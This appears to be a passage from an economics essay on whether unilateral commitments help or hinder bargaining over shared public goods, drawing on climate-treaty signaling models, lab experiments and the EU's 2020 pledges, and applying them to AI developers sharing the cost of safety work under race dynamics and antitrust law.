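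To show that its cost is low, A has to contribute more than a bluffer would be willing to. Suppose A can extend its work, and that a full extension costs as much as the original contribution but is worth only 6 to each developer. A 40% extension would cost a bluffer a net 4 (0.4 × 10), which cancels the gain from bluffing, but it costs an honest A only 0.8 (0.4 × 2). B can therefore conclude from the larger contribution that A's cost is low, and it contributes too. A ends up with 11.2, compared with 2 if it had made an ordinary contribution and B had not contributed.

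Economists call this a separating equilibrium, an outcome in which parties with different private information act differently, so that their actions reveal it. Let U(L, s, l) be the payoff of a low-cost party that sends the signal s and convinces others that its cost is low, and let h stand for the belief that it is high. Brandt's two conditions are

U(L, s, l) ≥ U(L, qL, h) and U(H, s, l) ≤ U(H, qH, h),

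where H is a high-cost party, and qL and qH are the best each type can do if others believe that its cost is high. A low-cost party must find the signal worthwhile, and a high-cost party must not. In the example, a low-cost A compares 11.2 with 2, while a high-cost A gets 0 either way and has no reason to bluff.

Such a signal can exist only if acting on a large scale is relatively cheaper for the party with good news, which is called a single-crossing condition. Many signals may then satisfy both inequalities. Brandt selects the cheapest, reasoning that a rational party would not spend more than it needs to and that others should not suspect a bluff when bluffing could not benefit the bluffer. In the example, the cheapest signal is the 40% extension.

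The signal is costly for A but does not necessarily leave the pair worse off. The extension costs 3.2 and brings the two developers 4.8 between them. A would otherwise contribute too little for the pair, so contributing more to send the signal brings the total closer to the best level.

How closely the costs must match depends on how reluctant B is. When B's cost may differ from A's, B will follow only if, after seeing the signal, it thinks its own cost is at least 75% likely to be 8. With equal odds at the start, this requires a correlation of at least 0.5 between the two costs. Brandt similarly derives a correlation threshold below which unilateral action is not worthwhile. Early action is also less attractive if the study is unreliable or expensive. In the example, A would pay at most 5.6 for a study that always gave the right answer.

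B must also be unsure of its own cost. In Konrad and Thum's setting, each party knows its cost exactly, so B could learn nothing about its own cost from A's example, even if their costs were perfectly correlated. Brandt's model applies better to new methods that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

Brandt's historical case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. The negotiations seemed about to collapse until cheap substitutes appeared in the United States and producers there stood to gain from a ban. This shows how news about costs can help negotiations, but American firms had also gained a commercial interest in the treaty, so the case does not isolate the effect of the information. Brandt also suggests a political route. Industry groups resist regulation by arguing that it would cost too much, and this argument becomes less convincing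 once a similar country has made the cuts cheaply.

None of this measures the chance of agreement. The countries in Brandt's model never negotiate. The model's result is that the informed country and those that follow it make larger cuts.

### Learning that a partner will keep its word

*Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* (Jakob and Lessmann, 2011) addresses agreement more directly, because early action in its model can determine whether two regions cooperate at all. A region's benefit from the public good is private information, which matters to its partner because a region that benefits little would break the agreement.

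In the model, North pays South to cut emissions. If one side cheats, the other notices after a while and stops cooperating too. The numerical example measures everything as a percentage of world income. The cuts cost South 3 and are worth 1 to South and either 6 (high benefit) or 3 (low benefit) to North. The agreed payment is 3.27, and a cheater gets a fifth of the usual benefit before the other side reacts.

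A high-benefit North gets 2.73 by paying and 1.2 by cheating, so it pays. A low-benefit North would lose 0.27 by paying and gain 0.6 by cheating, so it cheats. South cannot tell which North it faces, so it cooperates only if it thinks there is at least a 39% chance that North's benefit is high. If South thinks the chance is lower, a high-benefit North gets no agreement, although both regions would gain from one.

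North can overcome this distrust by cutting its own emissions before the deal. Suppose these cuts cost it 8. A high-benefit North loses a net 2 on them and then gains 2.73 from the agreement. A low-benefit North would lose a net 5 and could gain only 0.6 by cheating later. Early cuts therefore show South that North's benefit is high, and South agrees to cooperate.

In general, with bN as North's benefit, k as the cost of its early cuts and T as its later payment, early action is a credible signal if

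- a low-benefit North would not imitate it: bN − k + δγbN ≤ 0;
- a high-benefit North finds it worthwhile: bN − k + δ(bN − T) ≥ 0.

Here γ is the fraction of the benefit that a cheater gets before the other side reacts, and δ is the weight of the later stage relative to the early one. With these numbers, both conditions hold for any δ between 0.73 and 8.33. Even a trustworthy North will not send the signal if δ is below this range, and a cheater will send it too if δ is above it.

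When both stages count equally, North ends up with 0.73 and South with 2.27, a total of 3. If South had known North's benefit from the start, the regions would have cooperated in both stages and gained 8. Signaling through early action therefore loses 5 of the possible 8, partly because the action costs more than it is worth to the two regions together and partly because it delays South's cheaper cuts. Both regions still do better than if South never trusted North, in which case both would get 0.

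This is consistent with Konrad and Thum, because the two models leave out different problems. Konrad and Thum assume that both parties keep any agreement, so B has no reason to care whether A is trustworthy. Jakob and Lessmann fix in advance how the regions share the gains, so North does not risk the deal by bargaining over its price. North's early cuts are also separate from the money it brings to the later deal. South gets that money only if it agrees, whereas B benefits from A's promised contribution even if it refuses.

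By contrast, the region that receives the money can gain by not cooperating early. If North does not know South's benefit, it may offer a payment of 2.43, which is enough only for a South that benefits a lot from its own cuts. A South that benefits less can refuse at first, show that it needs 3.27, and get a better offer later. If South cooperates early, North concludes that the low payment was enough and does not raise it. In the example, waiting is credible evidence of a low benefit as long as the later stage counts no more than 1.12 times as much as the early one. Above that level, a South with a high benefit would wait too.

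Early action therefore helps a party that needs to signal that it will pay, but hurts one that wants to be paid more. Jakob and Lessmann contrast their model with Bac's 1996 model, in which countries that care strongly about the environment delay acting. These countries have the same private information as North, but they gain by hiding it because others might then act in their place.

### Showing how much one stands to lose

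Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, also study private information about how much countries care, but assume that a treaty follows. Each country knows only its own damage from pollution. Before the talks, the others observe how much it emits, and the treaty sets targets that depend on what they infer about its damage.

A country that convinces others that pollution harms it badly gets a treaty with stricter targets for everyone, including itself. It wants to be seen as a high-damage country if it gains more from the others' extra cuts than it loses from its own. A low-damage country would also like to be seen that way, so the high-damage country has to cut deeply enough before the talks to make imitation unprofitable. When this works, total emissions fall. The conditions for separating the two types have the same form as in Brandt's earlier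 model, but here agreement is certain and the effect measured is on the amount of pollution.

The weak point is Brandt and Nannerup's assumption that evidence of high damage makes everyone accept stricter targets, though they argue that it fits several standard solutions, including the one that is best for the world as a whole. They acknowledge that a country's own extra burden may outweigh what it gains from others. The country would then want to look less affected and would cut too little before the talks. Side payments can also make a strong interest a disadvantage. If A had committed and were known to value B's contribution at 12 instead of 10, B would ask for a payment of 12 when making the proposal.

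Brandt had earlier argued that unilateral action reveals costs but not damage, because one country's cuts barely change total pollution, so other countries learn nothing about the effects of pollution. The two views are compatible if damage includes how seriously a government and its voters take the problem. A country can show this by how much it is willing to spend, even if the climate hardly changes.

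Brandt and Nannerup suggest that the European Union's proposal to cut emissions by 30% could have been such a signal. But that offer was conditional and cost the EU little unless others joined. Only costly action is convincing in their model, so the EU's unconditional 20% target fits their theory better.

### When the proposer does not know what the other side wants

In Helm and Wirl's model, the proposer can have a reason to act early. Only the other country knows how much it is willing to pay to protect the climate, and in an earlier version of the model, its cost of cutting emissions is private too. Helm and Wirl find that the proposer often has an interest in cutting its own emissions even more than a standard contract would require.

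In their explanation, each country's emissions affect the other, and what the other country gets without an agreement depends on its private information. A country that cares a lot about the climate gains more from the proposer's early cuts than one that cares little. Early action therefore changes how much the proposer must concede to each possible partner. Helm and Wirl (2014) show in a related model, in *The principal–agent model with multilateral externalities*, that the proposer uses its own emissions alongside subsidies to persuade the other country to take part.

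A variation on the running example, much simpler than Helm and Wirl's model, shows why private benefits can have a different effect from private costs. Suppose both costs are public, 18 for A and 14 for B. Each contribution is worth 10 to A and v to B. Only B knows v, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 14. A makes the offer.

Without a commitment, the deal brings B two contributions that it would not otherwise get, so B accepts any payment of at least 14 − 2v, which lies between −14 and 2. A's best offer is to ask B to pay 6, which B accepts half the time. If A has committed, B gets A's contribution anyway, so the deal adds only B's own contribution. B then needs a payment of at least 14 − v, which lies between 0 and 8. A's best offer is to pay B 5, which B accepts 62.5% of the time.

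The commitment raises the payment B needs by 10 on average, as in the original example. But it also halves the range A has to guess within, because v now affects B's decision through one contribution instead of two. Here the smaller uncertainty outweighs the smaller stake, so agreement becomes more likely. If both contributions cost 16, the two effects cancel and the chance of agreement stays at 50%. If A's contribution costs 14 and B's costs 18, the commitment lowers the chance to 37.5%.

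A proposer's commitment can therefore make agreement more likely when benefits are private, which it can never do in the running example, where only costs are private. With private benefits, a commitment helps when it comes from the developer whose contribution is more expensive, although people usually expect the developer with the cheaper contribution to lead.

A still has no reason to commit here, because committing lowers its expected payoff from 4 to about −4.9. In Helm and Wirl's model, countries can choose how much to cut, and acting first can benefit the proposer. But their central result is about total emissions, not whether the other country signs.

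## Do other kinds of commitment do better?

An unconditional promise weakens A's bargaining position because B gets A's contribution whether or not B contributes. A can avoid this by committing to contribute only if B does, with no payment either way. In the running example, B then gets 10 − cB by contributing and 0 by staying out, so B contributes whatever its cost. Agreement is certain, and the expected total surplus is 10, the most the two developers can reach.

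With this conditional commitment, A gets 10 − cA, or 5 on average, compared with 5.83 from bargaining without a commitment and −2.5 after an unconditional one. The terms match the safe deal with no side payment, except that A can no longer hold out for more. If A later demanded a payment of 2, B could refuse and contribute anyway, which would trigger A's contribution. Giving up hard bargaining lowers A's payoff by cA²/40, which is 0.4 when cA is 4 and never more than 2.5. When A makes the offer, it would still rather not commit, but it loses far less than it would from an unconditional promise.

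If B makes the offer, A gains from the conditional promise. Without it, B asks for a payment of cB/2, which leaves A with 2.92 on average. The promise lets A refuse to pay, because B would contribute in its own interest if the talks failed. This raises A's expected payoff to 5 and the chance of agreement from 75% to 100%. Even if a coin toss decides who proposes, A expects 5 instead of 4.38. In the running example, this is the only promise to contribute that a self-interested A might choose to make.

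A must be able to check that B has contributed. If A and B must do their work at the same time, A's promise has to depend on B's commitment instead of B's finished work. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces such conditional commitments to a 2010 paper by Kalai and colleagues, and notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma.

### When some costs are above 10

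Every B accepts the promise only because c never exceeds 10. Suppose again that costs range from 0 to 20 and that either both developers contribute or neither does. A B with a c of 13 would lose 3 by accepting, so it refuses. If cA is 4, the pair misses a surplus of 3, although any payment from A to B between 3 and 6 would have made the deal acceptable to both. An A with a c above 10 would not make the promise at all.

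The conditional promise leads to the same outcomes as the fixed deal with no side payment, which succeeds a quarter of the time and yields an average total surplus of 2.5. A take-it-or-leave-it offer from A would have the same success rate and average surplus. With such offers, A secures some deals when its own cost is above 10 but loses others when both costs are low. The conditional promise therefore has no advantage on average once costs vary this much.

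Reaching more of the worthwhile deals takes a payment that depends on the costs, and both sides then have a reason to exaggerate again.

### Disclosing costs on condition

The developers could not exaggerate their costs if they had to prove them. But a developer may not want to hand over the proof before it knows how the other will use it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study parties that can make disclosure conditional too. Each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other party's device. The device then determines whether to disclose its owner's private information and what its owner will do.

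Suppose A and B submit identical devices. If the other device is the same, each device discloses its developer's true cost. If the two costs add up to no more than 20, both developers contribute and a payment splits the surplus equally. If the other device is different, the device discloses nothing and its developer does not contribute.

With costs of 4 and 13, A pays B 4.5 and each developer gains 1.5. B can't pretend that its cost is 15, because disclosure reveals the true figure. Submitting a different device wouldn't help B either, since A would then stay out and B could get at most 0. The developers reach every worthwhile deal, for an average surplus of 3.33, while the best scheme without disclosure or outside money yields 2.81. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which is about parties that can misreport.

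DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs as long as each party, whatever its private information, expects at least what it could secure if the others punished it. The proof requires commitments that bind and can respond to each other, disclosure that rules out lying, and a way to punish a party without disclosing anything to it. They present this as an upper limit on cooperation and acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

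The theorem also does not determine which outcome the developers will reach. A pair of devices that never contribute is also an equilibrium, and so is a pair that gives A nearly all the surplus. The developers would still have to settle on one pair, which is itself a bargaining problem.

Often it is enough that B can disclose its cost. If B's cost were high, B would prove it to get better terms, so A would take silence as a sign of a low cost. This reasoning fails if the proof also exposes something else. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

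In the example, suppose a strong army would win 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and fighting costs each country a tenth of the territory's value. A weak country 2 then accepts 30% of the territory, while a strong one needs 70%. Country 1 prefers offering 30% if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, so a strong country 2 ends up at war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack.

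With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to make an offer that a strong country would accept and not to exploit the weak point. The condition would be unnecessary if the inspectors could assess the army without seeing the weak point. An AI developer might be in country 2's position if it could prove its cost only by showing a rival its unreleased models.

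A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because a harmless difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design programs that respond to what the other program does. Two such programs could wait forever for each other's answer, so each has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking. In a chain of simulations, some level eventually stops checking, and its answer passes back up the chain. Cooperating without checking makes the programs slightly exploitable. They also have to read each other's source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes as potentially impractical.

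### One rule for everyone

People can negotiate a simpler conditional commitment without any such technology. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three kinds of negotiation in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. Participants were in groups of four, and each unit a member invested in a public good returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to every member, so they faced the same dilemma as A and B. In the main experiment, members differed in how much money they had and how much they benefited from the public good.

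Members first chose whether to join the talks, then exchanged proposals for three minutes. In one format, each participant committed only to its own investment. In another, participants had to agree unanimously on a package of separate amounts for each of them. In the third, each participant proposed a minimum investment for all participants, and the lowest proposal bound everyone in the talks.

The uniform minimum removes the risk of being exploited, since nobody has to invest more than they proposed. A participant with the lowest proposal also gains by raising it, because when four participants each invest one more unit, each gets back at least 1.6. The others lose nothing by proposing more. With only two developers and all-or-nothing contributions, the rule amounts to A's promise to contribute if B does.

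The table shows average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group, including members who stayed out of the talks.

| What the parties negotiated | Unequal parties, enforced | Unequal parties, not enforced | Equal parties, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's own commitment | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A package with separate amounts | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| A uniform minimum | 83% | 52% | 57% |

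The package failed mainly because participants often could not agree on one. Only 43% of these talks ended in a common commitment, though those that did reached 87% of the best level. Individual commitments avoided this problem, but participants promised too little. Free-riding by outsiders does not explain the differences, because 82% to 88% of members joined the enforced talks among unequal parties.

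When all four members were equal, the uniform minimum did no better than the package, because equal investments were then an obvious package to agree on. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that its advantage comes mainly from giving unequal parties something simple to agree on. Participants saw the payoffs each proposal implied, so the experiment does not show how the rule would perform if costs were private. Schmidt and Ockenfels also warn that with 192 countries, the lowest proposal could be close to nothing, and they suggest starting with a small club of major economies.

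### Pledges that everyone must approve

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relies on individual commitments, but the countries that joined also had to accept one another's. *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models this procedure. All parties announce their own contributions at the same time, and each must approve the whole list. If any party objects, they all start again after a delay.

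If each party knows how much the others lose from delay, requiring approval for pledges may not raise contributions. A party can pledge slightly less than the others expect from the next round, and they will approve because they would lose more by waiting. Since every party can do this, there is an equilibrium in which each contributes only what it would have without an agreement.

But negotiators rarely know exactly how willing the others are to hold up a deal. That willingness may depend on the news or other urgent business. A smaller pledge is then more likely to draw an objection, so the parties pledge more. Harstad finds that the more uncertainty there is about a party's patience, the more weight the others give to its payoff. They give it less weight if the parties tend to be patient at the same time, because an objection is then most likely when delay does the pledging party little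 harm.

In the earlier example, two equal countries would each cut 6 units of emissions if they acted alone, although 12 each would be best for the pair. By Harstad's formula, they would pledge 9 units each if each gave the other's payoff half the weight of its own.

Uncertainty increases the public good in Harstad's model, but it causes deals to fail in the running example. In both, a party that isn't sure what the others will accept tends to offer better terms. For the two developers, better terms only move money from one to the other, because each contribution is all or nothing. In Harstad's model, better terms mean larger contributions, though the pledges are still generally inefficient because each party weighs the payoffs in its own way.

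### The European Union's two pledges

Before the Copenhagen conference, the European Union pledged an unconditional emissions cut of 20% by 2020 and a conditional one of 30%. According to EUbusiness, its leaders made both promises in 2007 and put the 20% target into law at the end of 2008. Just before the conference, the European Council said the 30% cut depended on "comparable emission reductions" by other developed countries and adequate contributions by developing ones.

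TerraDaily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reported that other major industrialised powers did not reciprocate at Copenhagen. In January 2010, European diplomats decided to keep the 30% offer open but not to move to 30% alone, according to EUobserver. French and German ministers later voiced concerns about a European Commission proposal on deeper cuts, and the French minister repeated that the EU would adopt 30% if other major economies made comparable efforts. The EU did not raise its 2020 target, according to the Climate Policy Info Hub.

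The EU's emissions fell past that level anyway, reaching 31% below 1990 levels in 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU has collectively met its 2020 targets, but more effort is needed* (2021). But they fell by 10% in the final year alone, and Recycling Magazine reported that the European Environment Agency linked that drop strongly to the pandemic. Without it, the cut since 1990 would have been about 23%.

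The offer differed from A's conditional promise in three ways that probably weakened it. Other countries would benefit from the 20% cut whatever they did, so the EU was offering only the additional 10 points in return for their efforts. Words such as "comparable" and "adequate" left room for dispute about whether anyone had met the condition. The condition also covered many countries, so no government could trigger the larger cut alone. We can't tell from this case whether a fully conditional pledge would have brought in more countries.

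### Commitments to refuse

Like Schelling's house buyer, B could instead commit to refusing a bad deal. Suppose the costs are known to be 4 and 6. If B first binds itself to reject any deal that leaves it with less than 9, A has to settle for 1 instead of the whole surplus of 10.

When costs are private, B can commit to a minimum payment before A makes its offer. B then faces the same choice as if it made the offer itself, so it insists on cB/2. The chance of agreement stays at 75%, but the expected payoffs swap, to 5.83 for B and 2.92 for A. B therefore gains from its commitment, and the two sides' combined expected payoff is unchanged.

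The danger is that both developers do this, each binding itself to the demand it would make as the proposer without knowing what the other is doing. If A's cost is 4 and B's is 6, A insists on receiving at least 2 and B insists on receiving at least 3. No payment can satisfy both, so the talks fail, although a deal without a payment would have given A 6 and B 4. The talks fail in the same way at every pair of costs above zero.

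According to Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), Vincent Crawford was the first to formalise Schelling's idea, in 1982. Researchers have since modelled how such deadlocks arise. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoglu show that leaders can gain leverage from public commitments even if neither side has private information. But if both leaders make them, war becomes a possible equilibrium outcome, which Tarar and Leventoglu see as a reason to negotiate in secret.

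In a single round of Pei's model, anyone who commits demands everything. A party gains nothing by committing to a share no larger than it would get by staying flexible, and once both sides know this, moderate demands above that share aren't worthwhile either. Pei shows that this can change when bargaining is repeated and each division becomes the default for the next round. Patient parties can then reach equilibria in which both almost always demand exactly half, if the cost of committing is small.

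People in the laboratory make moderate demands too. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena bargained over 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, the proposer did not see the responder's minimum before making the offer. In another, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In the third, both players could commit at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds, each with a new partner.

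A self-interested responder who could commit should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 it would get anyway, but no responder did. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and they earned 1.24 euros more per round than responders who could not commit. By the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely if only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely if both could. Proposers earned about as much as they did without commitments, so the responders' gains came largely from deals that would otherwise have failed.

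When both players could commit, almost all eventually demanded 5 or 6 euros, and deadlock became rare. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities explain the restraint better than a dislike of unequal payoffs alone.

These players knew how much money there was to divide, so they could easily recognise an equal split. A and B don't know the size of their surplus, so they would find it harder to make compatible demands. The nearest equivalent is for each developer to commit to refusing any deal in which it pays the other, which leaves only the joint deal with no side payment.

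## Does the result carry over to AI developers sharing the cost of safety?

No published paper appears to apply Konrad and Thum's model to AI developers. Economists have modelled AI companies that invest in safety, bargain over fees or race each other, but none of these models combines private costs, a joint contribution and a promise made before the talks. Whether the result carries over depends on how well the model's assumptions fit the industry. When the assumptions are changed one at a time in the running example, some changes remove or reverse the effect, while others make it larger.

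### Which safety work helps a rival?

In the running example, each contribution is worth as much to the other developer as to the one that makes it. Published methods for detecting deceptive behaviour come close to this, as do tests that other laboratories can run on their own models. An incident report fits less well. The developer that writes it already knows what went wrong, so nearly all the benefit goes to others.

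A company's work on its own product may not help rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies. The provider's safety training benefits every firm, while a firm's additional training benefits only itself. Even the provider's training transfers imperfectly, because it suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own training does. In the model, n units of the provider's data are equivalent to n^ρ units of a firm's own data, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is ½, 100 units of the provider's data replace only 10 of the firm's.

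Tsoy considers everyday accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. The training that prevents such accidents could be a public good if it also prevented a disaster that would strike every developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory would wipe out the value of every laboratory, so each bears only part of the danger it creates. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of a race for AI supremacy, assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. Careful developers in that model pay a cost and move more slowly, but their rivals cannot free-ride on their care.

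A's commitment has less effect when contributions benefit the other developer less, because A's promise gives away less that A could have used in bargaining. Suppose each contribution is still worth 10 to its maker but only 7.5 to the other developer. A's commitment then lowers the average chance of agreement from 50% to 37.5%, half the original drop. If the benefit to the other developer is 5, the chance is 25% with or without the commitment.

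In the extreme case, safety work earns a developer at least what it costs, so the developer does it without any promise or deal. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) contrasts vaccine developers, who have to show that a product is safe before they can profit from it, with the winner of an AI race, who can usually just deploy its system.

Rivals may also use better safety methods to go faster. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three laboratories race at a pace that carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace, but they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. A method that A shares with B may therefore be worth less to A than it would be if B didn't speed up.

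### Results that a developer can withhold

A's commitment improves B's fallback only if A cannot withhold the results. Suppose A commits to developing a safety tool but gives B access only if B joins the deal. If the talks fail, A still gets −cA, but B gets 0 instead of 10.

The commitment now makes A more eager to agree without making B harder to satisfy. A's best offer is the deal with no side payment, which every B accepts, so the chance of agreement rises from 75% to 100%. A's expected payoff falls only from 5.83 to 5. This reversal requires a benefit that A can withhold, such as access to a tool, but A cannot keep B from benefiting from a lower risk of a disaster that would strike them both.

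Tsoy's provider is in a similar position, because a firm that refuses to pay gets no access to the model. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then add their own training and compete for customers. Everyone knows all the costs, and by assumption the model benefits every party, so private information cannot cause the bargaining to fail.

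A provider that invests before bargaining can still invest too little. It has already paid for the training when it negotiates fees, and the fees return only part of the training's value. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and gets half of the gains from each deal, ρ is ½, and the firms still do some training of their own. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but their separate fee negotiations do not produce it.

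*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reverses this order. A general-purpose developer and a specialist first agree how to share revenue. The general-purpose developer then brings the model to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Before they negotiate, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for either party. A minimum for the specialist alone resembles a unilateral commitment, because the specialist has to reach it whatever the general-purpose developer does.

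An example with their payoff formulas shows how this can backfire. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two parties split equally, and adding n units costs a party n². Without regulation, each party adds 1 unit, so final safety is 2 and each earns 3.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8. The general-purpose developer adds nothing, because the specialist will supply all of it. The developer's payoff rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. If the regulator instead requires the general-purpose developer to reach 2 and the specialist to reach 4, each adds 2 units and gets a payoff of 4. Laufer and colleagues describe suitable minimums for both parties as a commitment mechanism that can benefit everyone.

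The parallel with Konrad and Thum is loose because the specialist has to replace whatever the other party leaves out, whereas A promises only its own contribution. The result is also in dispute. Laufer and colleagues find that minimum standards backfire in a wide variety of settings, but in Tsoy's model they never reduce total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the fact that Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and do not directly model bargaining and competition among the firms that use the AI model.

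### Losing ground to the other developer

In the running example, a developer that contributes alone loses only the net cost of its work. A company that delays a release may also lose customers to its rival. If both delay, these losses can cancel out, but if A commits and the talks fail, only A falls behind.

If cA is 4 and A loses a further 3 in this way, A's fallback drops from −4 to −7, which makes A more eager for a deal. But B's fallback improves by whatever B gains from A's delay.

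| Effect of A delaying alone | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's offer to B | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customers move | −4 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| A loses 3, B gains 1 | −7 | 11 | 7 | 60% |
| A loses 3, B gains 3 | −7 | 13 | 8 | 50% |
| A loses 3, B gains 5 | −7 | 15 | 9 | 40% |

Without the commitment, the chance is 80% in every row, because neither developer delays if the talks fail. If B gains exactly what A loses, rivalry makes the commitment more expensive for A but no more harmful to agreement. The commitment does less harm to agreement if some of A's customers go to a third company. It does more harm if B gains more than A loses, perhaps because B can charge more once its closest competitor has fallen behind.

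Developers that contribute to safety may also lose sales to a competitor outside the talks. If each contribution costs the developer making it a further 2 in lost sales, A's commitment lowers the average chance of agreement from 55% to 40%. This drop is smaller than in the running example, mainly because agreement was already less likely without the commitment.

Rivals may also respond to a commitment even without a deal. In Gan's scenario, one of three laboratories cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The other two cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had made the full cut.

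Gan finds that such a response depends on the size of the prize for commercial leadership. With three similar laboratories, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A rival that slows down unprompted gives A part of what A would have bargained for, so A has less reason to make a generous offer.

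In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of a slowdown also depends on what the firms expect of each other. The same slowdown can lead to lasting restraint or only make the leader lose its advantage. When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, two outcomes are stable. In one, the leader keeps to a safe pace while its rival catches up, and both then stay at that pace. In the other, both race. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The firms do not bargain, so the model cannot show whether a promise would change the terms of a deal.

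### What does the other side not know?

AI developers probably know more about each other's costs than A and B do. They use similar computing hardware, hire from the same pool of researchers and face many of the same technical problems, so each can infer something about the others' costs from its own. Knowing more weakens the effect, which disappeared in the earlier example where A knew that cB was between 4 and 7.

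The cost of lost time is harder to estimate, because it depends on B's unreleased products and on what B expects its competitors to release. The private part of the cost may be small for joint research that delays no product, but it may be most of the cost of a slowdown, so Konrad and Thum's assumption fits slowdowns better.

Developers may also hide how much they value safety. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is likely gains more from a rival's safety work than one that does not. When this benefit is private, a commitment by the developer making the offer can now either raise or lower the chance of agreement.

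Race models have considered private information, but mainly about progress. Fudenberg and Koh cite Emery-Xu and colleagues' 2024 model of how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. In a variant of their own model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. At intermediate risk, they can only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

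### Can rivals pay each other?

AI developers could make side payments by lending computing capacity, buying access to a safety tool or paying into a shared fund. If the fund hired an outside organisation, both developers could see what the work costs, and a commitment would mostly affect who pays. But the developers would again have a reason to exaggerate their costs if the fund reimbursed them for their own work.

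Payments in kind may also be worth less to the recipient than to the giver. Suppose the computing time that one developer lends is worth only 80% as much to the other. An uncommitted A then asks for less, because what B can give is worth less to it, and the average chance of agreement rises to 80%. A committed A has to compensate B with computing time that B values less, and the chance falls to 40%. The gap between the two cases grows from 25 to 40 percentage points. It is largest when the developers cannot compensate each other at all, because agreement is then certain without a commitment and refusal is almost certain with one.

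Competition law affects which payments are realistic. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) pointed to a tension between competition law and proposals for AI companies to cooperate, including by redistributing "windfall" profits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had argued in 2020 that widespread commitments to share benefits could reduce developers' incentives to race, since each would gain from the others' success. Sharing would compensate a developer that fell behind, but it would also tie competitors' profits together.

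American authorities are more relaxed about exchanging technical information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as threat signatures, not sensitive information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Two developers that told each other their costs would therefore be less certain that the exchange was legal.

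Agreements to slow down carry more legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities could treat them as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. It adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, offers only partial protection. Paying a rival to delay a release would look much like paying it not to compete, while a fee for using a safety tool is an ordinary sale. The predicted effect is likely to be strongest for slowdowns because payments for them are hardest to arrange.

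AI developers disagree about whether antitrust law needs to change. The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's top lobbyist said companies didn't need one to discuss safety. The FTC's chairman said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. According to Mondaq, several current and former officials think existing law leaves room for genuine safety work.

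The question remained open in late 2026. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described a new lawsuit over alleged coordination of this kind. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such agreements needed special protection.

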